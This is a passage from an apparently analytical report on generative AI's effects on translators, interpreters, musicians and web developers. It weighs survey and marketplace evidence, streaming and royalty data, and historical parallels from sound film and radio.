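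In the ELIS results, the 2024 respondents expected growth, but the 2025 respondents reported a decline. Excessive pessimism alone would not produce this pattern, because habitually gloomy respondents should have forecast worse results than those that followed. This is only a rough check on whether respondents exaggerate, since the two groups were not the same people and both could still have overstated their troubles.

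Translators often don't know why the amount of work they get has changed. A client who stops ordering may have switched to a chatbot, found a cheaper translator or cut its budget. In the Quebec survey, many respondents were unsure whether AI had cost them work. When ELIS Research asked language companies to explain the fall in their business, 77 percent blamed structural changes in the industry, mainly technology, and 9 percent blamed outside causes such as the economy. Another 14 percent expected business to return to normal. The freelance marketplace studies are better evidence that AI was the cause because they compare translators with other occupations. Surveys are more useful for learning how the remaining work has changed.

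### Legal, medical and literary work, and interpreting

In 2023, Lee argued that specialised fields such as law and medicine would protect human translators. The 2025 ELIS survey supports him on medicine but not on law. Health care and government were the leading sectors for independents, but legal work fell from 11 to 8 percent of the total, and law and finance had some of the worst activity trends of any sector in 2024. Part of the fall in the legal share is due to new categories in that year's questionnaire, which took work from the old ones, but this doesn't explain the poor results within legal work.

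Translators in culture and marketing did better than average. Bowker and Rodrigues add that the 2026 ELIS survey reported more business in entertainment, arts and culture. The Society of Authors found that a third of translators had lost work to AI by January 2024. Both findings can be true, because a sector can grow while many people in it lose clients, and the ELIS category includes museums and festivals as well as books.

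Chechelnitsky and colleagues found that legal and medical translators cared most about consistency and literal accuracy, while those in marketing and literature thought about the effect on the reader. One said that a text about meditation "has to be meditative". A post-editor can correct a wrong dosage in a medical leaflet without changing the rest of the draft, but a dull advertisement may have no single error to correct, so she may have to rewrite it.

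Within each field, clients tend to give the easy texts to machines. Jean-François Cuennet, who translates from German to French for Swiss agencies, charities and companies, gets less work now, and he told Ara that the texts he receives are difficult because machines translate the easy ones.

Losing easy texts can lower a translator's hourly income even if her rate per word stays the same. Suppose she translates 700 words an hour of easy text and 350 of difficult text, and used to get the same number of words of each. She averaged about 467 words an hour. With only difficult texts left, she translates 350 words an hour and earns 25 percent less.

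Interpreters have fared better than translators. In the ELIS survey, more interpreters than translators said they earned enough, although interpreters' situation had also worsened since the previous year. ELIS Research also cites outside research showing that companies focused on interpreting and audiovisual work did much better in 2024 than those focused on text. Čermoch's subtitle rates show that audiovisual companies can do well while some of the people who work for them earn less.

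CIOL told its members in 2026 that AI was far from reliable for interpreting, especially in public services and high-stakes settings. CIOL has an interest in saying so, but it also admitted that AI had improved faster than it expected. It said the old message that AI handles non-European languages poorly was probably out of date for a growing number of them. Oddmund Braaten, the head of Interprefy, told TNW that machines cannot match interpreters at reading body language and tone of voice. His company sells machine translation for live events, so he had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

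### Translators who adapt and translators who refuse

The interviews by Mao and Zheng are the best source on translators who gained from AI. About half of the interviewees who already had post-editing experience found drafts from generative AI easier to revise than those from older machine translation. One began working in additional languages by post-editing AI drafts. Novices valued AI as a way to learn, and several experienced translators said it made up for gaps in their knowledge. Some academic clients had come to value translators more because they needed someone to correct errors AI had introduced.

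Translators can find a tool useful and still be worse off since it arrived. Just over half of the 41 interviewees reported lower rates, tighter deadlines and less work, and considered these effects more severe than those of earlier machine translation. An internet company had dissolved its whole translation department, and a state-owned enterprise had given its translators secretarial duties. One video game translator found his creative work credited to AI.

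Mao and Zheng also asked the interviewees how they saw themselves before and after adopting AI. For 63.4 percent, AI had changed little about their professional identity. Another 24.3 percent felt that this identity had eroded, and 12.2 percent thought translators should redefine their profession around AI skills. Those who viewed their new role more favourably called themselves supervisors, gatekeepers or "translators with wings". Novices more often felt marginalised, and one term translators chose was "word babysitters".

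In a separate survey of 268 translators, Mao and Zheng found that those who knew more about AI were less dissatisfied with its effect on their jobs. They left out 84 people who didn't use generative AI, so their sample omits many of its critics. Causation may also run the other way, since people who dislike AI have less reason to learn about it. All the factors in their statistical model together explained only 8.5 percent of the variation in dissatisfaction and 1.6 percent in perceived loss of status. Learning to use AI well may improve a translator's mood, but on this evidence it explains little of why some translators are more satisfied than others.

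In the French survey of 2022, 57 percent of translators refused all post-editing because they found it uninteresting or badly paid. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so most of them were probably refusing to correct the output of older systems. Translators who accepted post-editing got about 20 percent of their business from it on average. In the UK survey, post-editing made up an average of 23.5 percent of respondents' work, and more than half of the work of nearly a fifth of them. Respondents who did more of it felt less fairly paid and less suited to their jobs. Experienced translators were also less engaged by it.

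Refusing post-editing work can make financial sense. Suppose a skilled translator works only 1.1 times as fast with a machine draft, and the agency pays half the usual rate. She earns 55 percent of her old hourly income, so 22 hours of ordinary translation bring in as much as 40 hours of post-editing. If she can find more than 22 hours a week at the full rate, she earns more by refusing. A translator who works twice as fast with the draft earns the same hourly income either way. Merali's finding that faster translators gained little from better models suggests that many skilled translators are in the first translator's position, although speed on one short text is only a rough measure of skill.

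The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people replace them as they leave. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts this when a machine takes over the most expert part of a job. If the replacements are satisfied with the lower rate, a survey of current post-editors could find improving morale while the trade loses its most skilled members.

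Some translators refuse to use AI on principle. One told CIOL that the responsible way to use AI in translation is not to use it, citing the environment, copyright, confidentiality and quality. They can keep refusing as long as enough clients will pay for translation from scratch. The Financial Times has also heard that more companies are dropping the human check and publishing machine translations unedited.

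Future post-editors may find it harder to acquire the judgement the work requires. Trainees used to learn on simple texts, which increasingly go to machines. Of the 48 respondents in Quebec who could supervise students on work placements, 13 were no longer willing to do so because of AI, while AI had made 10 less willing and 7 more willing. Among the language companies in the ELIS survey, the share that accepted no interns rose from 25 percent to 35 percent in a year, mostly because they lacked the staff or were too small.

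## Musicians and generated music

An advertiser who uses a music generator gets a finished recording and may not need to pay a musician at all, whereas an agency that machine-translates a text often still pays a freelancer to correct it. On Suno and Udio, the best-known generators, a user types a description such as "slow country ballad about a lost dog", with or without lyrics, and about a minute later gets a complete song with singing and accompaniment. The generator also chooses the rhythm, which a person still had to do when using a drum machine.

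Companies train music generators on large collections of recordings. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs. One turns sound into a sequence of short codes and predicts the next code, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The other, called a diffusion model, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into music. Suno, one of these companies, has reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million. That equals about 1 percent of the world's recorded music revenue in 2025, which was $31.7 billion according to *Music Industry Hits Record $31.7B as Artists Go Direct-to-Fan* (Beach, 2026).

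### The work that generators can take first

Music generators compete most directly with music that people don't buy for the musician's name, such as library music, background tracks for videos and apps, and jingles. They also compete with demos, the rough recordings songwriters use to pitch a song, and with the parts session players add to demos. The buyer wants a certain mood and length and can judge the result by listening. Garicano expects the price of a task to collapse under these conditions. Jingle writers may have some protection, because an advertiser may want to own its tune, and US copyright doesn't cover machine-generated music without enough human authorship.

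In September 2024, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri ran a test that resembled a real commission, which they report in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2026). Myndstream, a wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works, wrote briefs for a calming piece and an upbeat piece. A human producer and Suno each made a piece from each brief, and the researchers used Suno's music after a single round of generation, without editing. They played the four one-minute clips to 152 people.

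Overall, 51 percent of choices favoured Suno's music and 43 percent the producer's. But when the researchers asked which piece better created the intended mood, 59 percent of answers favoured the producer and 34 percent Suno. The gap varied by mood. Among the 51 people who heard the clips without labels, half found Suno's calming piece more effective than the producer's, but only 12 percent preferred its upbeat piece on this measure. The study used only one pair of clips for each mood, so another producer or another attempt by Suno could have changed the result. Still, a company that needed calming music could have used Suno's piece instead of the producer's with little loss in effectiveness.

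The experiment doesn't show that composers are losing commissions, and there is no reliable estimate of how many musicians have lost work to generated music. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises studies of generative AI on freelance marketplaces, which cover writing, translation, coding and images but not music. The thirteen kinds of work that Qiao, Rui and Xiong compared don't include music either. The closest parallel is image creation, where Demirci and colleagues found that job postings fell by 17 percent. Clients rarely care who made a drawing for a leaflet or a piece of background music, but the size of the effect could be quite different for music.

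A study could compare job postings for jingles and background tracks with postings for work that music generators can't do, such as playing at weddings, before and after Suno's music became convincing. As with translators, official headcounts are unlikely to settle how AI has affected musicians' jobs.

Surveys of creative workers measure their use of AI and their opinions more than the work they have lost. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 86 percent of whom used generative AI. Adobe sells generative AI tools, and its "creators" do many kinds of work besides music. The figure also counts musicians who use AI to polish a mix together with those who generate whole songs. *Dream Machine* reports on a British government consultation on AI and copyright, which drew more than 11,500 responses. Of those who replied through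 the government's website, 88 percent wanted AI companies to be required to get a licence in every case.

### Uploads and listening

The best data on generated music come from the French streaming service Deezer, which scans new tracks with software that detects fully generated ones. The earlier figures below are from Deezer (2025), and the later ones are from the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

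| | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated tracks received per day | Over 50,000 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Share of daily uploads | 34 percent | Over 50 percent on peak days |
| Share of all streams | About 0.5 percent | 1 to 3 percent |
| Share of those streams that were fraudulent | Up to 70 percent | Up to 85 percent (for 2025) |

Generated tracks made up more than half of a day's uploads on Deezer for the first time in the summer of 2026, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives an estimate that almost 40 percent of the music released in July 2026 used AI. The figures measure different things, since a band can use AI on a song without generating all of it.

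Deezer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its detection software to other companies. Its published counts are also not quite consistent. It detected more than 42 million generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Of these, 13.4 million were from 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. That leaves almost 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 a day that Deezer says it receives. Perhaps the software also found older tracks that it had missed.

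The contrast between half of uploads and 3 percent of streams makes generated music look less popular than it is. Uploads are all new, while people spend much of their listening time on songs released years ago, so new human tracks also have a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer also leaves generated tracks out of its recommendations, which probably lowers their share of streams compared with services that recommend them. Even so, many generated tracks seem to have no audience. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete generated tracks that nobody had played for six months, along with those used for fraud.

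Fraud explains why people upload tracks that hardly anyone wants to hear. A fraudster can generate thousands of tracks and have automated accounts play each one a few times, which is harder to spot than one unknown song with a million plays. If 70 percent of the streams of generated music in 2025 were fraudulent, the genuine ones were about 0.15 percent of all streams. Applying the 85 percent figure to the 2026 share gives 0.15 to 0.45 percent, so the genuine share may have tripled or not grown at all. Both fraud figures are upper limits, so the genuine shares could be higher.

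### How streaming income is divided

Most streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to plays. In simplified form,

payment to a rights holder = pool × (plays of their tracks ÷ all plays that count)

Subscribers pay the same fee however much they listen, so extra plays don't enlarge the royalty pool. A track that nobody plays takes nothing from that pool, which is why generated music could make up half of uploads and earn almost no money.

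Suppose a service pays out €1 million a month, all of it to human musicians, and generated tracks then reach 3 percent of plays. If the service counts every play, the human musicians share €970,000, and one who used to earn €500 gets €485. If it detects that 85 percent of generated-track plays are fraudulent and excludes them, as Deezer does, generated tracks receive about 0.46 percent of the pool, and the same musician gets about €498.

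Such a loss is small compared with the recent growth of the royalty pools. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, over 10 percent more than the year before, according to IBA Global Insight's *Music matters*. Changes in royalty rates could also matter more than this loss. In October 2026 Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google filed proposals for what they should pay American songwriters from 2028 to 2032, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to pay* (2026).

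Some musicians could lose much more than the average of 3 percent. Suppose music for sleep and study makes up 10 percent of plays, and generated tracks take their 3 percent of all plays entirely from that music. The share going to the musicians who make it would fall from 10 percent to 7, and they would lose 30 percent of their streaming income, while singers with loyal fans would lose nothing. Deezer's published figures don't break listening down by type of music, so they can't show whether this is happening.

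### What listeners can hear and what they will pay for

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide which were fully AI-generated. Deezer, which commissioned the survey, reported that 97 percent failed. All three tracks were rock; two were generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

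If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, someone guessing by coin toss would have passed 12.5 percent of the time. Only 3 percent passed, so people did worse than chance. They may have mistaken the generated tracks for human ones, the old recording for a generated one, or both. People who judged two of the three tracks correctly also failed. The result shows that good generated rock can fool most people, but the percentage would have been different with other tracks. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, 57 percent of the listeners without labels identified the upbeat clips correctly, but only 14 percent identified the calming ones correctly.

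The Ipsos survey did not measure what listeners would pay for generated music. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether he plays generated or human songs, so the fee doesn't show whether he values them equally, even if he can't hear the difference. Two-thirds of streaming users would listen to generated music at least once out of curiosity, but 45 percent wanted to filter it out, and 69 percent of all respondents thought it should earn lower payouts than human music. When Ipsos repeated the survey a year later, 61 percent would listen once and 41 percent wanted a filter, according to Deezer (2026).

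People don't always act on these opinions, partly because they don't know when music is generated. In the second survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated music. Yet of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one such track. These figures come from different groups of people, and someone with one generated track in a large library may rarely listen to it.

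Some people do pay for generated music. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, a wholly AI-generated act, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads, the German broadcaster DW reported. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with modest sales.

Many listeners seem to value music more when they know a person made it. When Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri labelled the calming clips correctly, 41 percent preferred Suno's. When they swapped the labels, so that Suno's clip was presented as human-made, 72 percent preferred it. They also cite a 2021 study by Tigre Moura and Maw, whose participants said they were unlikely to buy AI music, although knowing its origin did not change how they rated it.

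This preference should protect established artists more than anonymous composers, because fans choose an artist partly for who the artist is. In the 2026 survey, 54 percent of respondents found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45 percent accepted using AI to produce, mix or master a track. Concerts depend even more on who is performing, and composers of background music usually have no fans to buy tickets. One commentator told IBA Global Insight that tours offer popular artists more reliable profit than the "small drip feed" of streaming.

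### The forecast for 2028

The most quoted forecast of musicians' losses comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. In December 2024 it published a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, which estimated that generative AI would put 24 percent of music creators' income at risk by 2028 (*Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI*, CISAC's announcement). PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) estimated the losses at €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years. Generated music was projected to take about 60 percent of music libraries' revenue by 2028, and 20 percent of streaming platforms' revenue according to MusicRadar's *By 2028 AI music is projected to account for 20 percent*.

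CISAC says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies", so it has an interest in a high forecast. The forecast also assumes that current conditions continue, so new licences or laws would change it.

PMP Strategy's "24 percent at risk" is measured against projected 2028 income without generative AI, not against today's income. If €4 billion is 24 percent, that projected income is about €16.7 billion. Songwriters and composers collected €12.59 billion through CISAC's members in 2024, up 7.2 percent, according to Music Week's *Music creator royalties up 7.2% in 2024*. Another four years of growth at that rate would bring the total to nearly €16.7 billion, and the predicted loss would reduce it to about €12.7 billion. If the study counts the same kind of income, its forecast therefore amounts to almost no growth between 2024 and 2028,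 before adjusting for inflation.

The first year after the forecast was better than predicted. Collections for all kinds of creative work rose by 11.3 percent in 2025, to about €15.5 billion, according to *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026). About 52 percent of the increase came from the American Mechanical Licensing Collective, whose figures CISAC included for the first time. Without it, collections grew by about 5 percent.

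Schlinger's figures imply that music creators collected about €14 billion in 2025, or €13.2 billion without the new member. A loss that started from zero in 2024 and grew by €1 billion a year would reach €4 billion in 2028 and add up to €10 billion. On that path, creators would have collected about €12.5 billion in 2025, slightly less than the year before. Even without the new member, they collected roughly €700 million more than that.

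| | Collected by music creators in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Growth at the 2024 rate, without generative AI | €13.5 billion |
| The same, less a loss of €1 billion | €12.5 billion |
| Actual, without the new member | About €13.2 billion |

The actual figure is also about €300 million below the path without AI, but generated music need not be the reason. Income from television and radio fell by about 3 percent, and exchange rates affect a total in euros. Digital income, where generated songs should reduce royalties most, grew by 27.9 percent, or by about 12 percent excluding the new member if all its money was digital. Royalties also reach collecting societies months or years after people hear the music, so part of the 2025 money comes from earlier listening. One year is too little to refute a forecast for 2028. A later slowdown would not confirm the forecast, because analysts had already predicted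 annual growth of about 7 percent from 2025 to 2028 as streaming services ran out of new subscribers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024*.

Record companies have kept growing too. American recorded music revenue rose by 6.9 percent in the first half of 2026, according to RIAA (2026), the labels' trade association. Even income from placing recordings in films, television and advertisements increased. But that money goes to the owners of existing, often famous recordings, so we can infer little from it about composers who write anonymous background tracks.

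Royalty collections leave out much of the work most at risk, because they don't include fees for writing a jingle, singing a demo or playing a session. CISAC's category for live and background use grew by 7.7 percent in 2025, but it combines concerts with music played in shops and restaurants. Generated music can replace only the latter, so growth in concerts could hide a fall in royalties from shops and restaurants.

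*Anticipatory Music Transformer*, a 2023 paper that introduced an early model for writing music, said the net effect on composers' employment was unclear. It suggested that cheaper production could create jobs if there was a lot of unmet demand for new music. This is Bessen's elasticity argument, and it fails if Suno makes the extra music without musicians.

### Who the licences pay

Licensing could return some of the money to musicians. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and Suno a month later, each time with a licensing deal. The remaining American music lawsuits against AI companies depend on whether training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which needs no permission or payment (Cooke, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers*, 2026). In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected that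 defence in a case won by the publisher Thomson Reuters (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training*, 2026). The case concerned legal text, but the music industry's trade bodies had backed Thomson Reuters. If courts apply the same reasoning to songs, companies that make music generators will have to buy licences.

Licence fees go to whoever owns the rights, usually a label and a publisher for commercial recordings. How much reaches the musicians depends on their contracts. According to Zhang and colleagues, when companies license training music at all, they usually negotiate a flat fee for a whole catalogue or genre. The fee doesn't rise with the generator's revenue or depend on how much each musician's work contributed to the output.

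Royalties based on each musician's contribution would be fairer, but nobody can yet measure that contribution well. Zhang and colleagues trained a music generator on 22 catalogues, then retrained it without each catalogue in turn to measure that catalogue's contribution. They compared the results with estimates from two faster methods that would be practical for a company. One method's scores moved in the opposite direction from the true contribution for 6 of the 22 catalogues, and the other's did for 3. With errors that large, royalties would depend largely on chance, and under their model fixed fees are the better choice for nearly all the creators.

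Session players and library composers, the two kinds of musician most exposed to music generators, would often get nothing under either system. Session players usually take a one-off fee and own no share of the recording, and library composers may have sold all rights to their tracks. By contrast, the fund that Petrillo's union won in the 1940s paid working musicians for live performances, whether or not they had played on the records that financed it.

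## What separated the workers who gained from those who lost

Music generators compete most directly with anonymous composers and session players, but anonymity alone doesn't determine who loses. Hollywood's studio players were also anonymous, and sound film gave them steady, well-paid work while half of the union's cinema musicians lost their jobs. None of the six explanations commonly offered for differences like this one fits all ten of these groups.

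| Group | Jobs | Pay | Content of the job | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema musicians, 1928–31 | Fell by half | Fell for many who found other work | Mostly vanished | Strong on jobs, anecdotal on pay |
| Hollywood studio players, around 1930 | Rose to about 250 or 300 | Rose | Same skill, no audience | Weak: union estimates and press reports |
| Musicians in highly urban counties under radio | Fell | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate: a causal method, but an uncertain gap between city and country |
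| Musicians in partly urban counties under radio | Rose | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Session players since the 1980s | Probably fell | Probably fell | Moved from playing towards programming | Weak: interviews and partial union counts |
| General freelance translators since 2016 | Fell on marketplaces | Fell for agency work | Moved from translating to correcting | Strong on marketplace jobs, moderate on the rest |
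| Transcreators | Steady in 2016–17, fell after ChatGPT | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate: records from one marketplace |
| Interpreters | Steady or slightly down | Better than translators', but worsening | Probably little changed | Weak: most sources combine them with translators or tutors |
| Literary translators | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear | Weak: small surveys |
| Freelance web developers | Rose in 2023, lost share of postings in 2025–26 | Rose in 2023 | Moved from simple websites towards apps and AI features | Mixed: studies disagree about 2023 |

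Some of the job losses that Qiao, Rui and Xiong found for interpreters may have been among language tutors, who are in the same category. Earnings in that category fell by about 15 percent, but the drop could be due to chance.

Some of the job losses among musicians that are easy to blame on the Yamaha DX7 synthesizer happened before it came out. Woodbridge and O'Hare include in their history of the synthesizer the BBC's plan of March 1980 to cut 172 orchestra posts and disband five of its eleven orchestras. After a strike that lasted until August, the BBC disbanded two. The DX7 came out in 1983, so it could not have caused those losses. It gave working musicians credible brass, strings and electric piano for about £1,500, and it was on roughly 40 percent of American number-one singles in 1986.

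For literary translators, opinion is easier to find than data. *Are Translators Necessary?* (Kronenberg, 2025) uses literary translation as a test case for whether people want a society that pushes workers aside and de-skills them. Answering that question wouldn't show how many contracts translators have lost.

### Whether the customer still needs a person

The explanation that fits the most groups is that workers lost out when customers could use the machine's output without them. Cinema owners could play a soundtrack without an orchestra, but film studios needed musicians to record one. Producers could program a drum machine without hiring a drummer, and clients can read a machine translation without hiring a translator. Interpreters work in live conversations, where a machine's mistakes are harder to catch and correct.

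The explanation fails for musicians in partly urban counties. People there, like those in cities, could listen to the radio without hiring a local band, yet the number of musicians rose. It also doesn't explain translators' pay, because agencies that want a corrected text still need a person but have cut the rate.

It is also hard to apply in advance. In 2023 Lee described Marc Eybert-Guillon, whose firm translates video games. He often had to translate a single word or short phrase, such as the label on a weapon, and might play an unreleased version of the game or ask its developers to find out what it meant. Lee thought the software of the time couldn't do this. But a game company that accepts an occasional wrong label doesn't need that much care, so measuring the software's accuracy isn't enough to predict whether the company will keep paying a translator.

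### Developers and translators

Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that pay falls when a machine takes over the expert part of a job and rises when it takes over the routine part. The Financial Times newsletter makes a similar argument by comparing translators with software developers. Coding agents, AI programs that write code with little supervision, now do much of the typing, so experienced developers spend more time thinking about the bigger picture, coordinating teams and applying their own taste. Translators still do the checking but have lost the part that the newsletter considers creative, working out how to convey a meaning in another language. The newsletter concludes that AI has so far favoured experienced people in software and de-skilled translation.

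This comparison has a hindsight problem. Writing code looks like the routine part of a developer's job now that machines do it, but employers used to pay people well for it. If a task counts as routine because workers prospered after losing it, the explanation can never be wrong. Autor and Thompson avoid this by rating tasks from the wording of job descriptions, which doesn't depend on how the workers fared.

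The comparison also mixes the effect of AI with the effect of the employer. Chechelnitsky and colleagues found that translators had uses for generative AI, mainly when they could choose whether and when to use it. AI does the same part of the work for a translator who uses it for her own clients as for a post-editor, but only the first can keep her full rate.

Among the other groups, the theory fits session drummers, who lost the playing that took years to learn. It fails for cinema musicians, most of whom had no tasks left, and for Hollywood studio players, whose pay rose although no machine took over any of their playing. It can't explain the difference between the two radio groups either, because the same broadcasts did the same work in both kinds of county. Pay figures are too poor to test it on transcreators, interpreters or literary translators.

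The newsletter leaves open whether translators are a special case, since few jobs are so close to what a language model does internally.

### New demand and endless copies

Cheaper supply can help workers if it leads customers to buy much more. Mauri uses this to explain why radio helped musicians in partly urban counties. But most musicians were in the wrong place to benefit. In 1930, 89 percent of them lived in urban areas, compared with 56 percent of the population.

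Extra demand helps workers only if machines can't meet it alone. New demand also helped Hollywood's players when thousands of cinemas needed soundtracks, and web developers when companies began to order chatbots. It didn't help cinema musicians, who lost their jobs while weekly attendance nearly doubled. It has done little for general translators, presumably because machines supply most of the extra translation without them. Home studios let many more people record, but they often used machines instead of hiring session players. Much of interpreters' work comes from schools, hospitals and legal requirements, so cheaper supply can't be what protected them.

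Rosen's point that one performance can serve everybody explains why a few hundred musicians in Hollywood could replace thousands in cinemas. It partly fits session players, since a manufacturer could sell the same drum sound to every studio, and it fits interpreters, since each conversation they interpret happens only once. It doesn't explain why musicians in partly urban counties gained from broadcasts that anyone with a radio could hear, or why general translators and transcreators lost work even though they translate each text to order. One literary translation can serve every reader, but nothing suggests that AI has turned a few literary translators into stars. The theory also doesn't explain why web developers' fortunes changed within three years.

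### Presence, liability and trust

Interpreters are the best evidence that workers are safer when the buyer wants someone in the room or someone to answer for mistakes. Being in the room protects workers when the person who values their presence also does the hiring, or when colleagues the employer can't replace refuse to work without them, as Broadway's actors refused to work without musicians in 2003. Cinema musicians were in the room every night, but theatre owners hired them and could save as much as $3,000 a week by dismissing them, according to the H-Soz-Kult review of Kraft's book. Audiences who might have preferred live music kept buying tickets.

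Performing in person doesn't explain why the two groups of radio musicians fared differently, because both played live. Hollywood's studio musicians and the web developers of 2023 gained without meeting the public.

Liability hasn't reliably protected translators either. Legal work did badly in the 2025 ELIS survey, even though a mistake in a contract can be expensive. If trust in a particular writer protected transcreators before 2022, it didn't afterwards. Such trust may still help literary translators whose publishers know their work, but no survey has isolated that effect.

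### Who sets the price

Control over prices explains pay better than it explains the number of jobs. Chechelnitsky and colleagues argue that when a client or agency runs a text through a machine first, having a draft that "need only be fixed" becomes a reason to change the terms of the work. They cite Joss Moorkens, a translation researcher, who likens this to a digital form of Taylorism, the practice of splitting work into small, closely watched steps that less skilled people can do.

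*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) attributes translators' dislike of post-editing more to how companies fit the software into the work than to the software itself. It describes a split market, in which the cheaper end is under threat while the premium end still needs good translators. It also mentions claims of a talent shortage in subtitling, where one agency cut its rate by 70 percent. A general shortage of subtitlers should have pushed rates up, so agencies were more likely short of skilled people willing to work at the new rates.

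This explanation fits web developers, who can buy their own AI tools and often charge by the project. It partly fits session players, since drummers who bought a machine and learned to program it kept some of the work. It fits Hollywood's players badly, because they had little control over their recordings and were still well paid.

Whether workers set their own prices can't explain who kept a job. Transcreators sold their work on the same marketplace in 2017 and in 2023, and lost work only in the later period. Both groups of musicians affected by radio faced the same broadcasters. Even if cinema musicians had set their own fees, they would still have been competing with a soundtrack that cost almost nothing extra per showing. Nobody has compared interpreters and literary translators who set their own prices with those who don't.

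Two of the six explanations therefore account for most of the difference between the workers who gained and those who lost. Whether customers still need a person mostly determines how much work there is, and control over the price mostly determines what it pays. Musicians in partly urban counties are the exception, and new demand best explains their outcomes.

### Transcreation

In 2017 a translator looking for a safe specialism had good reason to choose transcreation. Google's neural system had reduced transactions in ordinary translation by 13 to 20 percent but had no detectable effect on transcreation, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

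Google's system produced a close equivalent of whatever text it received. That works for an instruction manual, but an English slogan built on a pun needs a different slogan in Polish. ChatGPT can also follow instructions, so a client can ask it for ten Polish slogans to sell running shoes to teenagers and pick one.

Because ChatGPT reduced demand for both kinds of work, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal conclude that findings about which work resists an older, predictive AI system don't necessarily apply to generative AI. Transcreation was as creative in 2023 as in 2017, so its creativity can't explain the change. The difference was that by 2023 clients could use what the machine produced.

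There is little sign of an advertising slump, which could have had the same effect, in the records that Qiao, Rui and Xiong collected. Freelancers in marketing, public relations and brand strategy took on 21 percent more jobs relative to construction designers. That figure is probably too high, and the two studies may not have used the same marketplace, but it doesn't suggest that clients had stopped buying marketing. They may have kept buying it and written the foreign-language versions themselves.

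The estimate for 2022 and 2023 is less certain than the one for 2016 and 2017, because ChatGPT affected almost every language, leaving few for comparison. Marketplace records also leave out advertisers who go through agencies. If the premium end of the market is holding up, the losses may have fallen mainly on transcreators who worked for small clients.

### Web developers

Qiao, Rui and Xiong cite a trial in which programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote a small web server 55.8 percent faster than those without it. In their own data, American web developers benefited more from ChatGPT than those elsewhere, and Americans were its largest group of users. Among translators, location made no significant difference. This pattern fits the idea that developers gained because they used ChatGPT themselves and translators lost because their clients used it. But American developers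 may also have had an advantage unrelated to AI, such as a stronger home economy.

Project size may also have mattered. Web development jobs on the site averaged $2,226 and translation jobs $320. A larger project probably has more parts that a client can't build alone, such as design, payments and a database that have to work together.

But the gain grew little as AI improved. Developers had 7 percent more jobs than expected in January 2023 and 9 percent more in October, and GPT-4 by itself added 0.1 percent. Developers may have been close to the inflection point. Clients and developers may have needed longer than seven months to make use of GPT-4, or part of the gain may have come from something other than AI.

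Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, web development's share of Upwork postings fell, according to Chin and colleagues. Web and mobile design also lost 0.68 percentage points, and scripts and utilities, which are small programs for a single purpose, lost 0.35. Mobile development and software testing gained, so the net change across the five categories was only −0.16 points. Clients were still hiring programmers, but they were ordering fewer of the websites and small scripts that a coding agent can produce for someone who doesn't program.

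Some of the new work was in postings that involved AI. Compared with other postings in the same category and month, these had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher but hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher. When they led to an hourly contract, the freelancer worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, so developers who won this work mostly gained by working more hours. Between 2023 and 2025, chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8 percent to 17.8 percent of the tasks in these postings, while jobs connecting AI to existing applications gained share.

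The two results are compatible with the explanation that worked for transcreation. In 2023 a client needed a developer to get a working website from ChatGPT, but by 2026 many could get a simple one from a coding agent. The results don't prove that the same people gained and then lost, because Qiao, Rui and Xiong counted jobs per freelancer and Chin and colleagues measured shares of postings.

### How long gains last

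The cases of web developers and transcreators both suggest that an occupation's favourable position can be temporary. This was true of projectionists in the late 1920s. Sound films at first came with separate discs, and cinemas paid projectionists more to keep the discs in step with the picture and adjust the volume during the show. By April 1931 the studios had adopted standard prints with uniform sound levels and stopped sending out volume instructions, according to *Labor Troubles*. The skill that had raised projectionists' pay was scarce for only about four years.

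Radio musicians had a similar experience. For a while, advertisers sponsored live bands, such as Rudy Vallée's on NBC, but broadcasters increasingly dismissed their local orchestras and played records instead.

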